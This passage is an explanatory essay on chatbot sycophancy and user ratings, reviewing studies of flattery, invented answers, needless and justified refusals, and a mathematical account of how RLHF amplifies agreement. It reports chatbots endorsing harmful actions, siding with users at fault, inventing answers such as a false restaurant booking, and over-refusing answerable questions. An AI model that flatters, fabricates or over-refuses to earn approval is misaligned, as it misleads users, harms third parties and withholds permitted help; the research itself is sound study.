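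A drift of less than two points a month is much too slow to explain a spike like the one on 29 August 2025, but it could have contributed to the complaints about GPT-4, which built up over months. A company can check whether the model or its users changed by continuing to show users an old, unchanged model alongside the current one. If ratings of both fall together, the users have probably changed. Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 unchanged models, 17 of which appeared to be getting worse. When they subtracted the trend in votes on other models, the average monthly increase in "both are bad" votes shrank from 1.40 points to 0.19.

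### How much a complaint reveals

The few people who rate answers also tend to be unusually pleased or unusually cross. Let *q* be the share of users who are satisfied, and suppose that a dissatisfied user is *k* times as likely to leave a rating as a satisfied one. The share of ratings that are positive is then

*q* / (*q* + *k*(1 − *q*)).

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) mentions a product whose ratings were 34% positive although its true quality was 83%. The example deserves some caution because it comes from an earlier publication of their own method, but the arithmetic is plausible. The gap would appear if dissatisfied users were about 9.5 times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied users (*k* ≈ 9.5).

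They also simulated biased feedback on a public dataset. The plain average of the ratings missed true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their statistical correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when they supplied rough figures for how often users press thumbs-up and how much more readily users press thumbs-down. Without those figures, similar corrections still missed by 22 to 33 points.

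This bias matters less if a company only wants to spot a new fault. If satisfaction in the example fell from 83% to 80% and *k* stayed the same, the share of positive ratings would fall from 34% to 30%, slightly more than the real drop. The bias matters more when the company has to choose which of two old faults to fix. If people who ask about code complain more readily than people who ask about recipes, a small fault in code can look worse than a large one in recipes.

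Written complaints contain more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but researchers disagree about how useful they are. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) showed a stronger model users' criticism of earlier answers, had it rewrite those answers, and tested whether the rewrites were good training data. The criticism helped on a test of short questions written by researchers, but not on a test of longer, more complex requests.

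Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the complaints are useful, but that the usual ways of measuring improvement don't capture this. They had two models revise 1,000 answers that users had criticised. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it could read the criticism and 70% when it couldn't, and the smaller one in 53% and 26%. For the cases where only the revision based on the criticism had fixed the problem, the researchers asked another model which of the two revisions was better. It chose the one with the fix 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

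Some of Liu and colleagues' own figures fit this explanation. They had a strong model rewrite answers based on a user's criticism, then used a reward model to compare the rewrites with answers the same strong model had written from scratch. The reward model scored the rewrite higher 19% of the time when it wasn't given the criticism and 48% of the time when it was. A company may learn from a complaint what the user wanted, which is hard to guess from the prompt alone.

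However, the evidence for the fixes is weaker than it looks. A model also judged whether each problem had been fixed, and on the real conversations it agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was strong (0.81) in a second experiment, in which the researchers planted known errors in good answers. Feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%. But a model that knew what the error was wrote the feedback, and few real users are so well informed.

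### Disliking the right answer

Companies have reason to reduce needless refusals, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3 Instant. But users also dislike justified refusals, as the founder did when her chatbot wouldn't write her script.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each evaluated 18 exchanges with an AI system. Some answers were correct, some were invented, and in some groups the system also sometimes replied that it was unable to answer. People were most satisfied with the correct answers, then the invented ones, and least satisfied with the refusals, even though they rated the invented answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

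An invented answer therefore looks like a failure that users notice and dislike, as long as the alternative is a correct answer. When the model doesn't know the correct answer, the alternative is to admit it. Users like that even less, so their ratings would favour the invention, as with the lie about the restaurant booking. The participants had little at stake because the researchers chose the questions from a standard test, but someone asking about the dose of a medicine might well prefer no answer to a wrong one.

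Explaining a refusal made people more satisfied with it, but only when refusals were rare. People also didn't rate the system's other answers as more accurate than those of a system that always answered, so companies gain little commercially from caution. Too much caution is also a fault. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 made the fewest errors when it answered but refused more than half of the questions it could have answered.

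In real conversations, refusals may provoke fewer complaints than these experiments suggest. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of the responses in two large collections of chats, and were about as common among responses that users criticised as among the rest. Praise was more worrying, because some users in one of the collections praised a model after persuading it to ignore its safety rules, to encourage it to go further. A company that trained on that praise would weaken justified refusals even if nobody had complained about them.

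Better wording can make a refusal less annoying. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 480 people different responses to potentially harmful requests. Responses that gave general information but left out the details needed to act on it reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The participants' actual reasons for asking made almost no difference. Yet the nine chatbots tested rarely responded this way. Six reward models also scored such responses lower than people did, so training on those scores would do little to make them more common.

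## Failures users notice but reward

The founder pressed thumbs-up partly because the chatbot called her plan exceptional, and the praise gave her no reason to look for the cash shortage in the fourth month. To show that real users also reward flattery that hurts them, researchers need evidence that people rate flattery above a franker answer and that the flattery leaves them worse off. They have plenty of evidence about the ratings but less about the harm.

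Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, looked for both. Stanford's article about personal advice is based on their research.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on three sets of prompts. One set contained 3,027 requests for personal advice. Another contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The last set contained 6,560 statements about possibly harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. A language model then sorted the answers that took a clear position by whether they endorsed the user's action.

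On the requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 49% more often. The paper doesn't make clear whether this is a relative increase, which would put the models' rate at about 58%, or an increase of 49 percentage points, which would put it at 88%. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit posts, although the forum had sided with none of these posters.

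The models endorsed the harmful action in 47% of the answers that took a clear position. A typical model took one on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so explicit endorsements made up roughly a tenth of all answers.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter published in Science in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng questioned the study's methods. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's concern that popular online comments and expert answers may be a poor guide to ordinary life, where people flatter each other too. Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on the chatbot's role. People use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion, and these roles call for different amounts of agreement. The researchers compared chatbots with strangers who had no stake in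 the dispute because many users see chatbots as neutral. Their results held when they used the judgments of online workers instead, but the researchers left open whether chatbots would look less unusual compared with the user's friends.

Even if friends are just as partial as flattering chatbots, most people know a friend is on their side and can allow for it. Participants in the experiments, however, often described the flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair".

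### One conversation

Cheng and colleagues preregistered the experiments, which had 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves as the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. One also varied whether the reply's tone was warm and human or neutral and mechanical, and the other varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it. In the last experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

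The table shows how much flattery changed people's answers, in points on a seven-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, supposed author varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
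| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
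| Intention to return | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

In the live chats, flattery made people about 25% more convinced that they were right, 10% less willing to make amends and 13% more inclined to come back. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

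In the imagined disputes, the forum had already found the person to be at fault, so participants who became surer they were right were probably moving away from the truth. But people have little at stake in somebody else's dispute. In the live chats, participants discussed real disputes from their own lives, but nobody knew who had been right, so some of those who left surer of themselves may have had good reason.

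The experiments also had no neutral chatbot to compare with the endorsing and critical ones, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore have arisen because criticism made people more apologetic, rather than because flattery made them less so.

All the participants lived in the United States, and they reported what they intended to do right after a single conversation. Nobody checked whether they later apologised, whether the relationship suffered, or whether they went back to the chatbot. One conversation also can't show whether people eventually tire of flattery or come to depend on it.

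### Three weeks

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) filled some of these gaps. The researchers, two of whom had also worked on the Science paper, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. All three chatbots had the same instructions about tone and differed only in how they responded to the user's views.

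People showed little sign of tiring of the flattery. Those with the flattering chatbot consistently felt more understood than those with the neutral one, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. Their feeling of being understood also grew faster over the three weeks, whereas the gap between the groups should have narrowed if people had learned to see through the flattery.

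The harm was modest. At the end of the study, people with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They spent just as much time with other people, showed no loss of intellectual humility, and didn't rate themselves more favourably against the average person. The researchers' analysis suggests that satisfaction fell partly because the chatbot made people feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did, so real conversations compared less well.

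One of their results is in tension with those of Cheng and colleagues. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot didn't make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one did. The two findings don't contradict each other, because blaming someone else isn't quite the same as feeling in the right. But they are consistent with the suspicion that criticism produced some of the gap in the earlier experiments.

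Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people talk briefly to all three chatbots, without labels, and pick the one they would most like to continue with. Of these, 54.6% picked the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while people who picked the challenging one more often mentioned objective advice. A company that gave everyone the most popular version would therefore give a flattering chatbot to the nearly half of people who preferred another.

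### Enough flattery

More flattery doesn't always earn more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one to put accuracy above agreement while staying respectful, one to flatter gently and one to flatter heavily, and gave the default version no special instructions. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version got 81.9% of questions right, the default 59.6% and the heavy flatterer 8.7%.

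The researchers then had 200 people discuss political questions such as a ban on single-use plastics, and another 198 get feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They didn't rate either flattering version significantly higher than the default.

The default version already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test, so more flattery may not have been able to raise approval further. Each version had only about 50 users per study, so the studies could also have missed a modest preference for extra flattery. Still, if the pattern holds, a company that makes its chatbot franker will lose approval, while one that makes it more flattering may gain none. The political discussions and emails gave no clear sign that users' preference harmed them, since the versions didn't differ detectably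 in the quality of the final emails or in how often people changed their opinions.

### Ratings before and after regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study, examined ratings that Claude users chose to give, whereas people in experiments give ratings because a researcher asks for them. The study covered three risks: that a conversation would lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's suspicion that colleagues are spying on them, call a user's partner a narcissist, or write a break-up message for the user to send word for word.

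Severe cases were rare among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software. When a user's beliefs were at risk, Claude seldom invented facts and more often agreed with something the user already believed. Most users were looking for that agreement.

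The researchers then classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk, whether to beliefs, values or actions, received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern was consistent across subject areas, so it can't simply be the result of users rating some subjects, such as relationship advice, more generously than others, such as coding.

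When a conversation contained signs that the harm had really happened, the ratings depended on the type of harm. The share of thumbs-up stayed above average when users had come to hold a false belief, and most of these users kept believing it. The share fell far below average when users had acted against their own values or adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs. Some users had sent a message that Claude wrote and came back to complain that it hadn't sounded like them, or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

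This split helps to locate the border between rewarded and unnoticed failures, because in both, the user may not know about the harm when they press thumbs-up. Suppose someone asks Claude for a message to an ex-partner, reads it and likes it. If the message is bad, it is at first a rewarded failure. It becomes a noticed one once the ex-partner blocks them and they want to press thumbs-down. The company could therefore learn of the harm by asking a week later, as it could with the failed restaurant booking.

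Waiting a week to ask for a rating doesn't make it more informative when a user falsely believes that colleagues are spying on them. The user sees that Claude agrees and likes it, so the failure is rewarded. A week later they will probably be just as sure, and the false belief will still hide the harm from them.

But part of the split comes from the method. The language model that classified the conversations often identified a harmful action by the user's regret, and people who regret a message will naturally mark it down. It identified false beliefs by signs of acceptance, such as thanking Claude for opening the user's eyes, and grateful people press thumbs-up. The data leave out anyone who regretted a message without telling Claude, so they can't show how most people feel after following bad advice.

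The higher ratings for risky conversations don't depend on regret, but they have other weaknesses. Users chose whether to rate, and they didn't see a franker answer to the same question, which they might have liked just as much. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, so a thumbs-up may not have been for the risky part. The classifier was within one level of a human's judgment more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, and mild and moderate risk are one level apart.

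Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model (also called a reward model) would favour risky answers. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into giving such answers, and drew 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then selected the answer that the preference model scored highest, increasing the number of candidates to apply more optimisation pressure. The share of risky answers changed little.

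Raw thumbs-up ratings would probably have raised it. The preference model didn't fully follow users' approval, perhaps because its training also covered honesty and harmlessness, but it did little to correct for that approval. The language model that graded the answers was also inconsistent, sometimes grading identical advice differently because one version added that the user knew best.

### Users who spot it

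Some users notice flattery and strongly dislike it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's largest ChatGPT forum, dating from the second half of 2025. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up tested it with bad business ideas, and it approved of them all. Others tested it by pretending to be somebody else, asking the same question in a different tone, or comparing its praise with criticism of the same work from Claude or Gemini.

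These users noticed the chatbot flattering them, saw it as a failure, and looked for ways around it. Some told it to challenge their reasoning, or worded their questions to hide the answer they hoped for. One user learned to skip the compliments, and another switched to xAI's Grok.

But other users on the forum welcomed the same behaviour. Noshin and colleagues estimated that about 10% of the discussion was positive about flattery and related behaviour and about 9.5% was negative. They counted emotional words in posts found by searching for terms related to flattery, so the figures don't show how common each view is among ChatGPT's users.

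*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found similarly mixed reactions among novices using chatbots to work on machine-learning problems. Twelve participants recalled chatbots giving inconsistent answers because they always agreed with the user. A few treated an upbeat tone as a warning that the answer might be wrong. Participants also felt they improved more with a less flattering chatbot. Yet one participant rated that chatbot low on reliability because it had contradicted their mistaken theory about the problem.

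Whether people recognise flattery seems to depend on what researchers ask them. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated how sycophantic chatbots were, and they scored highly sycophantic ones 2.3 standard deviations above less sycophantic ones, a very large gap for this kind of research. Participants in the Science study rated objectivity instead, and they judged flattering and critical chatbots equally objective.

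In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the ways researchers measure sycophancy and found none that tested how people perceive it. In one common test, researchers ask a model "Are you sure?" and count how often it abandons a correct answer. A model that does so may simply be unreliable, and users may not experience the change as flattery. Batzner and colleagues recommend a more modest term, such as "agreeableness bias", where nobody has measured perception.

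The newer experiments largely avoid this criticism because they asked people directly. It still applies to the count of endorsements by 11 models and to the classification of Claude's conversations, because both used language models as judges.

### Whose business is it?

If people enjoy a chatbot's support, a company that withholds it for their own good may seem presumptuous. Some of the Reddit users argued this from experience, crediting ChatGPT's validation with helping them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. One of them compared it to the unconditional acceptance that some psychotherapists offer patients. Another user defended a woman who had found comfort during her divorce in a chatbot that never challenged her, and argued that outsiders couldn't know what she needed. Many of the subscribers who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o would probably agree.

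Researchers who worry about flattery accept parts of this argument. Sharma and colleagues believe that people have to discover their own values, and that a chatbot which replaces a user's judgment with its own can disempower the user, even when the intentions are good. They don't consider deference harmful in itself, and they allow that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human desire to defer. In a letter quoted by Simanaitis, Meng warns that less flattery could also mean less of the empathy that attracts people to chatbots.

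The choices people made in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments also support the objection. In one experiment, people rated the flattering chatbot higher than the neutral one for emotional support but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. Those who later chose the flattering chatbot mostly wanted to feel understood, and it made them feel that way.

However, the objection is about a preference for warmth, and people in the experiments mainly rewarded agreement. When Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of a reply separately from its content, a warm tone had no significant effect on how people rated the reply or judged the dispute, while agreement affected both. In principle, a company could keep the friendly tone and drop the unearned agreement.

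Users might not feel that they had kept the warmth, though, because many may find disagreement itself cold. Naveed and Fain told their accurate version to be respectful, but participants found it less respectful than the others. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their chatbots the same tone, and people felt best understood by the one that agreed with them.

Users' regret is another reason not to take every thumbs-up at face value. The people who wished they hadn't sent messages Claude wrote were judging by their own standards, so nobody else had to decide that they had been wrong. So was a Reddit user who abandoned a project after realising that their confidence in it had come from ChatGPT's flattery. But this argument covers only people who come to regret something. Signs that users had acted against their own values appeared in just 0.018% of the Claude conversations, or about one in 5,500.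 The true rate is probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report regrets, but nobody knows how much higher.

A preference also counts for less when it rests on a false belief. For example, someone may ask a chatbot whether they behaved badly and mistake its reassurance for an independent opinion. In the Science study, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective.

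Correcting the misunderstanding may be hard. People trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgment just as much. Warning them that the reply was flattering, which the researchers didn't do, might have helped more. A company that wants to protect users from false beliefs must also decide which beliefs are false. This is fairly easy when a user claims to be a time-traveller, and much harder when a user describes only their own side of a quarrel.

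Harm to others is the strongest reason to override the user's preference, because the other person in a quarrel never agreed to the flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention that person's point of view. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "abusive" and advised users to leave them after hearing only the user's account. A user's autonomy doesn't cover damaging someone else's reputation or withholding an apology the user owes. But this argument doesn't apply to the founder, whose overpraised plan mostly endangers her own money.

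Companies can leave part of the decision to users by letting them choose between supportive and critical answers. About 8% of the Reddit discussion was already about custom instructions against flattery. With such a setting, the founder could ask for criticism of her business plan and encouragement after a bad day. But the people most likely to ask for criticism are those who already doubt the praise.

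## Why training on ratings strengthens what users reward

If people rate flattery above frankness, training a chatbot on their ratings should make it more flattering. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants. It also found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for how truthful the answer was. But people like correct answers too, so it wasn't obvious why training should strengthen agreement rather than truthfulness. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training strengthens agreement.

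### From preferences to behaviour

RLHF has two steps, and the first turns people's choices into rewards. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a reward *r*. The first answer's reward minus the second's is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first. If they prefer it 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 and the difference in reward is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If they are evenly split, the difference is zero.

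The second step trains the chatbot. Let *P*₀(*y*) be the probability that it gives answer *y* to a certain prompt before training, and *P*(*y*) the probability afterwards. Training looks for the *P* that maximises

average reward under *P* − (1/*β*) × KL(*P*, *P*₀).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot's answers have moved from its original ones, and it is zero only if they haven't moved at all. The number *β* is the optimisation pressure. A larger *β* makes drifting cheaper, so training goes further in search of reward. The best solution is

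*P*\*(*y*) = *P*₀(*y*) × e^(*βr*(*y*)) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the average of e^(*βr*) over the chatbot's original answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. With a little algebra, the quantity that training maximises becomes (ln *Z*)/*β* − KL(*P*, *P*\*)/*β*. The first term is the same whatever *P* is, and the second subtracts nothing only when *P* equals *P*\*. In this idealised form, training invents no new answers. It makes some of the chatbot's existing answers likelier and others rarer, according to their reward.

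Now let *g*(*y*) be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of *g* is the frequency of such agreement. Write E₀ for an average over the original answers. After training, the average of *g* is E₀[*g* e^(*βr*)]/*Z*, and *Z* is itself E₀[e^(*βr*)]. Subtracting the original frequency gives

change in frequency = (E₀[*g* e^(*βr*)] − E₀[*g*] × E₀[e^(*βr*)]) / *Z*.

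The expression in brackets is the covariance of *g* and e^(*βr*), which is positive when the two tend to be high together. So a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the exponential of pressure times reward among the answers the chatbot already gives. The same holds for any other behaviour an observer could mark as present or absent, including a broken table or a wrong tax threshold.

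### Three faults under the same pressure

Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot agrees with a false belief in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the other 70%. Raters who see one answer of each kind prefer the agreeing one 60% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every agreeing answer earns one fixed reward and every correction earns another.

If a correction has a reward of 0, an agreeing answer has a reward of 0.41. At a pressure of *β* = 1, e^(*βr*) is 1 for corrections and 1.5 for agreement. *Z* is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.15, so agreement rises from 30% to 0.45/1.15, or about 39%. For any *β*, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^*β*. It divides the odds of a fault that raters dislike 60:40 by the same amount, and leaves the odds unchanged for a fault that splits raters evenly.

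| Pressure (*β*) | Fault that raters prefer 60:40 | Fault that raters dislike 60:40 | Fault that leaves them at 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% | 30% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% | 30% |
| 10 | 96% | Under 1% | 30% |

The raters in this example choose the correction 40% of the time, so they aren't easily fooled. A chatbot that copied their taste would agree 60% of the time. A chatbot trained at a pressure of 5 agrees 76% of the time, because training increases the more popular kind of answer instead of matching how often raters choose it.

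In the founder's case, training on ratings should therefore make broken tables rare and undeserved praise common, while wrong tax thresholds should stay about as frequent as before. Advice to alarm a rival's customers could become more common, become rarer or stay about as frequent, depending on how users rate it.

An unnoticed failure, such as a wrong tax threshold, stays at 30% only if it is uncorrelated with everything else that users like or dislike. Suppose users prefer answers that state a threshold confidently to answers that suggest checking with the tax office, and the confident answers are also wrong more often. Training on ratings will then make wrong thresholds more common, even though no user rewards an answer for being wrong. It increases false reports about the restaurant table more directly, because users prefer them to honest ones.

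Pressure also adds up across updates. If a company updates its chatbot five times at a pressure of 1, starting each time from the previous version, and users' tastes stay the same, the five factors of 1.5 multiply and the result is the same as a single update at a pressure of 5. A series of low-pressure updates therefore isn't necessarily safer than one high-pressure update.

The meaning of a *β* value depends on the scale of the reward, so the table doesn't show how far training has moved a commercial chatbot. Shapira and colleagues use values from 1 to 100 in their calculations. Companies also combine user ratings with other signals. If OpenAI's reward for correctness lowers the score of an answer that agrees with a mistaken user by more than users' approval raises it, an answer that corrects the user scores higher overall, and training makes agreement less common.

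### When the prediction fails

Real answers of the same type don't all earn the same reward, and a few extreme scores can reverse the result. In an example like those Shapira and colleagues construct, every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 99 in 100 corrections have a reward of 0 and the other has a reward of 3. Agreement starts at 30% and rises to 49% at a pressure of 1, then falls to 39% at a pressure of 2 and below 10% at 3. The exponential grows so quickly that the rare excellent correction eventually outweighs all the ordinary answers. Conversely, if a few flattering answers earn extremely high rewards, heavy training can increase flattery even though people usually prefer a correction.

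Counting how often raters choose agreement also isn't enough to predict whether training will strengthen it. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing answers can have a lower average reward than corrections even when raters prefer them in nearly every comparison. This happens when a small share of agreeing answers are so bad that raters almost always reject them. Light training would then make agreement rarer, because the average reward determines the direction of change.

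Training on ratings increases flattery less when a chatbot is sure of its facts, because it rarely agrees with false beliefs to begin with. In the two-group example, the change is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the original frequency of agreement. If the chatbot agrees with the false belief in one answer in 1,000, a 60:40 preference and a pressure of 5 raise this only to about 0.8%. This protection is limited, because the odds of agreement grow by the same factor wherever they start, and at a pressure of 10 agreement reaches about 5%. The effect of the starting frequency suggests that flattery will spread first on matters where the chatbot has no firm view, such as how promising a business plan is.

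The theory idealises both steps of RLHF by assuming unlimited comparisons and training that finds the exact optimum. It is also simplest when a single number per answer can explain all of the raters' choices, which isn't always possible because people's preferences can be inconsistent. When no such number exists, the reward still favours agreement if the raters' bias is large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors.

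### Tests on real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether actual reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from standard tests and, in some prompts, added a mistaken guess from the user, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In other prompts, the user challenged the chatbot's first answer and asked if it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers collected 64 answers from a chatbot instructed to support the user and 64 from the same chatbot instructed to be accurate. They then scored all the answers with publicly available reward models trained on human preferences.

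The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was similar for three reward models, the largest of which had nearly 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. On most prompts, then, the correction had the higher average reward, so training on these rewards should have made the chatbot more truthful.

The figure of 30–40% is rough. Because the two sets of answers came from different instructions, they may have differed in tone, and the reward models may have rewarded an encouraging style rather than agreement itself. The researchers didn't control for length or warmth. Some of the prompts also have little to do with false beliefs, such as one in which the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue.

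The researchers next tested whether the tilt in reward predicts behaviour. They used best-of-*N* selection, in which a chatbot drafts *N* answers and the reward model picks the best one. This leaves the chatbot unchanged, but raising *N* affects its final answers much as raising *β* does. As *N* grew, the winning answer agreed with the user's mistake more often on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. A public model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with mistakes more often than the version it started from, though the researchers compared only one such pair.

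The researchers measured the tilt on one chatbot's answers and it predicted another chatbot's behaviour, so the match wasn't automatic. But they used the same reward model to sort the prompts and to pick the answers. Their test therefore supports the claim that reward shapes behaviour, but it doesn't show how much of the tilt came from human raters.

Best-of-*N* selection can also have a stronger effect than in the 60:40 example, because it uses only the order of the scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scores slightly higher than every correction. If a chatbot agrees 30% of the time, 76% of its sets of four drafts will contain at least one agreeing answer, and selection will always choose an agreeing answer from those sets, however small the difference in scores. Meta's experiment with hearts also used four drafts.

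### When the rater wrote the prompt

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might prefer agreement to truth. A rater may pick the kinder or more face-saving answer while knowing that the user is wrong. Or the rater may share the user's mistake and take the agreeing answer for the correct one. The second is most likely when the rater is the user. They therefore conjecture, but don't test, that ratings from users, such as thumbs and hearts, produce more sycophantic reward models and chatbots than ratings from independent annotators.

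If they are right, independent annotators should help most with beliefs that few people share. An annotator who has never met the founder has no reason to believe in her plan, and may well notice that the money runs out in the fourth month. But many annotators will share a user's popular misconception, such as the one about muscle and fat. Independence also does little about annotators who know better but choose the kinder answer out of sympathy.

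A company can't solve the problem by collecting equal numbers of opinions from each side of a debate. If raters favour answers that take the user's side, the reward model will still learn to score agreement highly, whether the user supports a policy or opposes it.

The thumbs-up ratings for risky conversations with Claude fit the conjecture, since many of those conversations confirmed something the user already believed. But without independent ratings of the same conversations, we can't tell whether authorship explains the ratings.

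### How much raters favour agreement

Direct evidence from preference data makes the mechanism look weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Meta, examined three datasets of human choices between chatbot answers. The first contains votes from Chatbot Arena. In the second, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had made the request themselves. The third, Community Alignment, was built to study diverse values and contains choices among four answers by annotators in five countries.

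To separate warranted agreement from sycophancy, the researchers had a language model judge whether each user's claims were valid and rate every answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. In the table below, the overall gap is how much more often the more agreeable of two answers was preferred than the less agreeable one. The last column gives the same gap for unwarranted agreement, which means failing to challenge a claim that needed correction.

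| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Overall gap (points) | Gap in unwarranted agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

Much of the agreement that raters preferred was with users who were right. When the user had made a valid factual claim, the gap was about 14 points in both Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. Preferred answers were also less likely to contradict users without good reason, by 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena and 2.5 in HH-RLHF. Training on these choices therefore partly teaches a chatbot not to argue needlessly. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that the chatbot may learn more broadly that agreement is rewarded.

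Their results agree with an earlier study that shares several authors with the Science paper on flattery. In that study, preferred answers showed slightly more social sycophancy than rejected ones across four datasets.

Small gaps in the ratings can nevertheless lead to large changes in behaviour. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, only comparisons in which exactly one of the two answers showed unwarranted agreement can create a gap in reward, so the ties drop out. Raters preferred the agreeing answer in about 58% of the remaining comparisons in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. In the simple example above, a pressure of 5 would raise the agreement rate from 30% to roughly 68%, 55% and 32%, respectively. This calculation is crude, because it pools thousands of different prompts and ignores everything else that distinguished the answers, but a gap of two points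 out of a hundred isn't necessarily negligible after training.

The datasets differ most where the user is wrong. On invalid claims about morality or relationships, the answers people preferred were more agreeable than the ones they rejected by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but less agreeable by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

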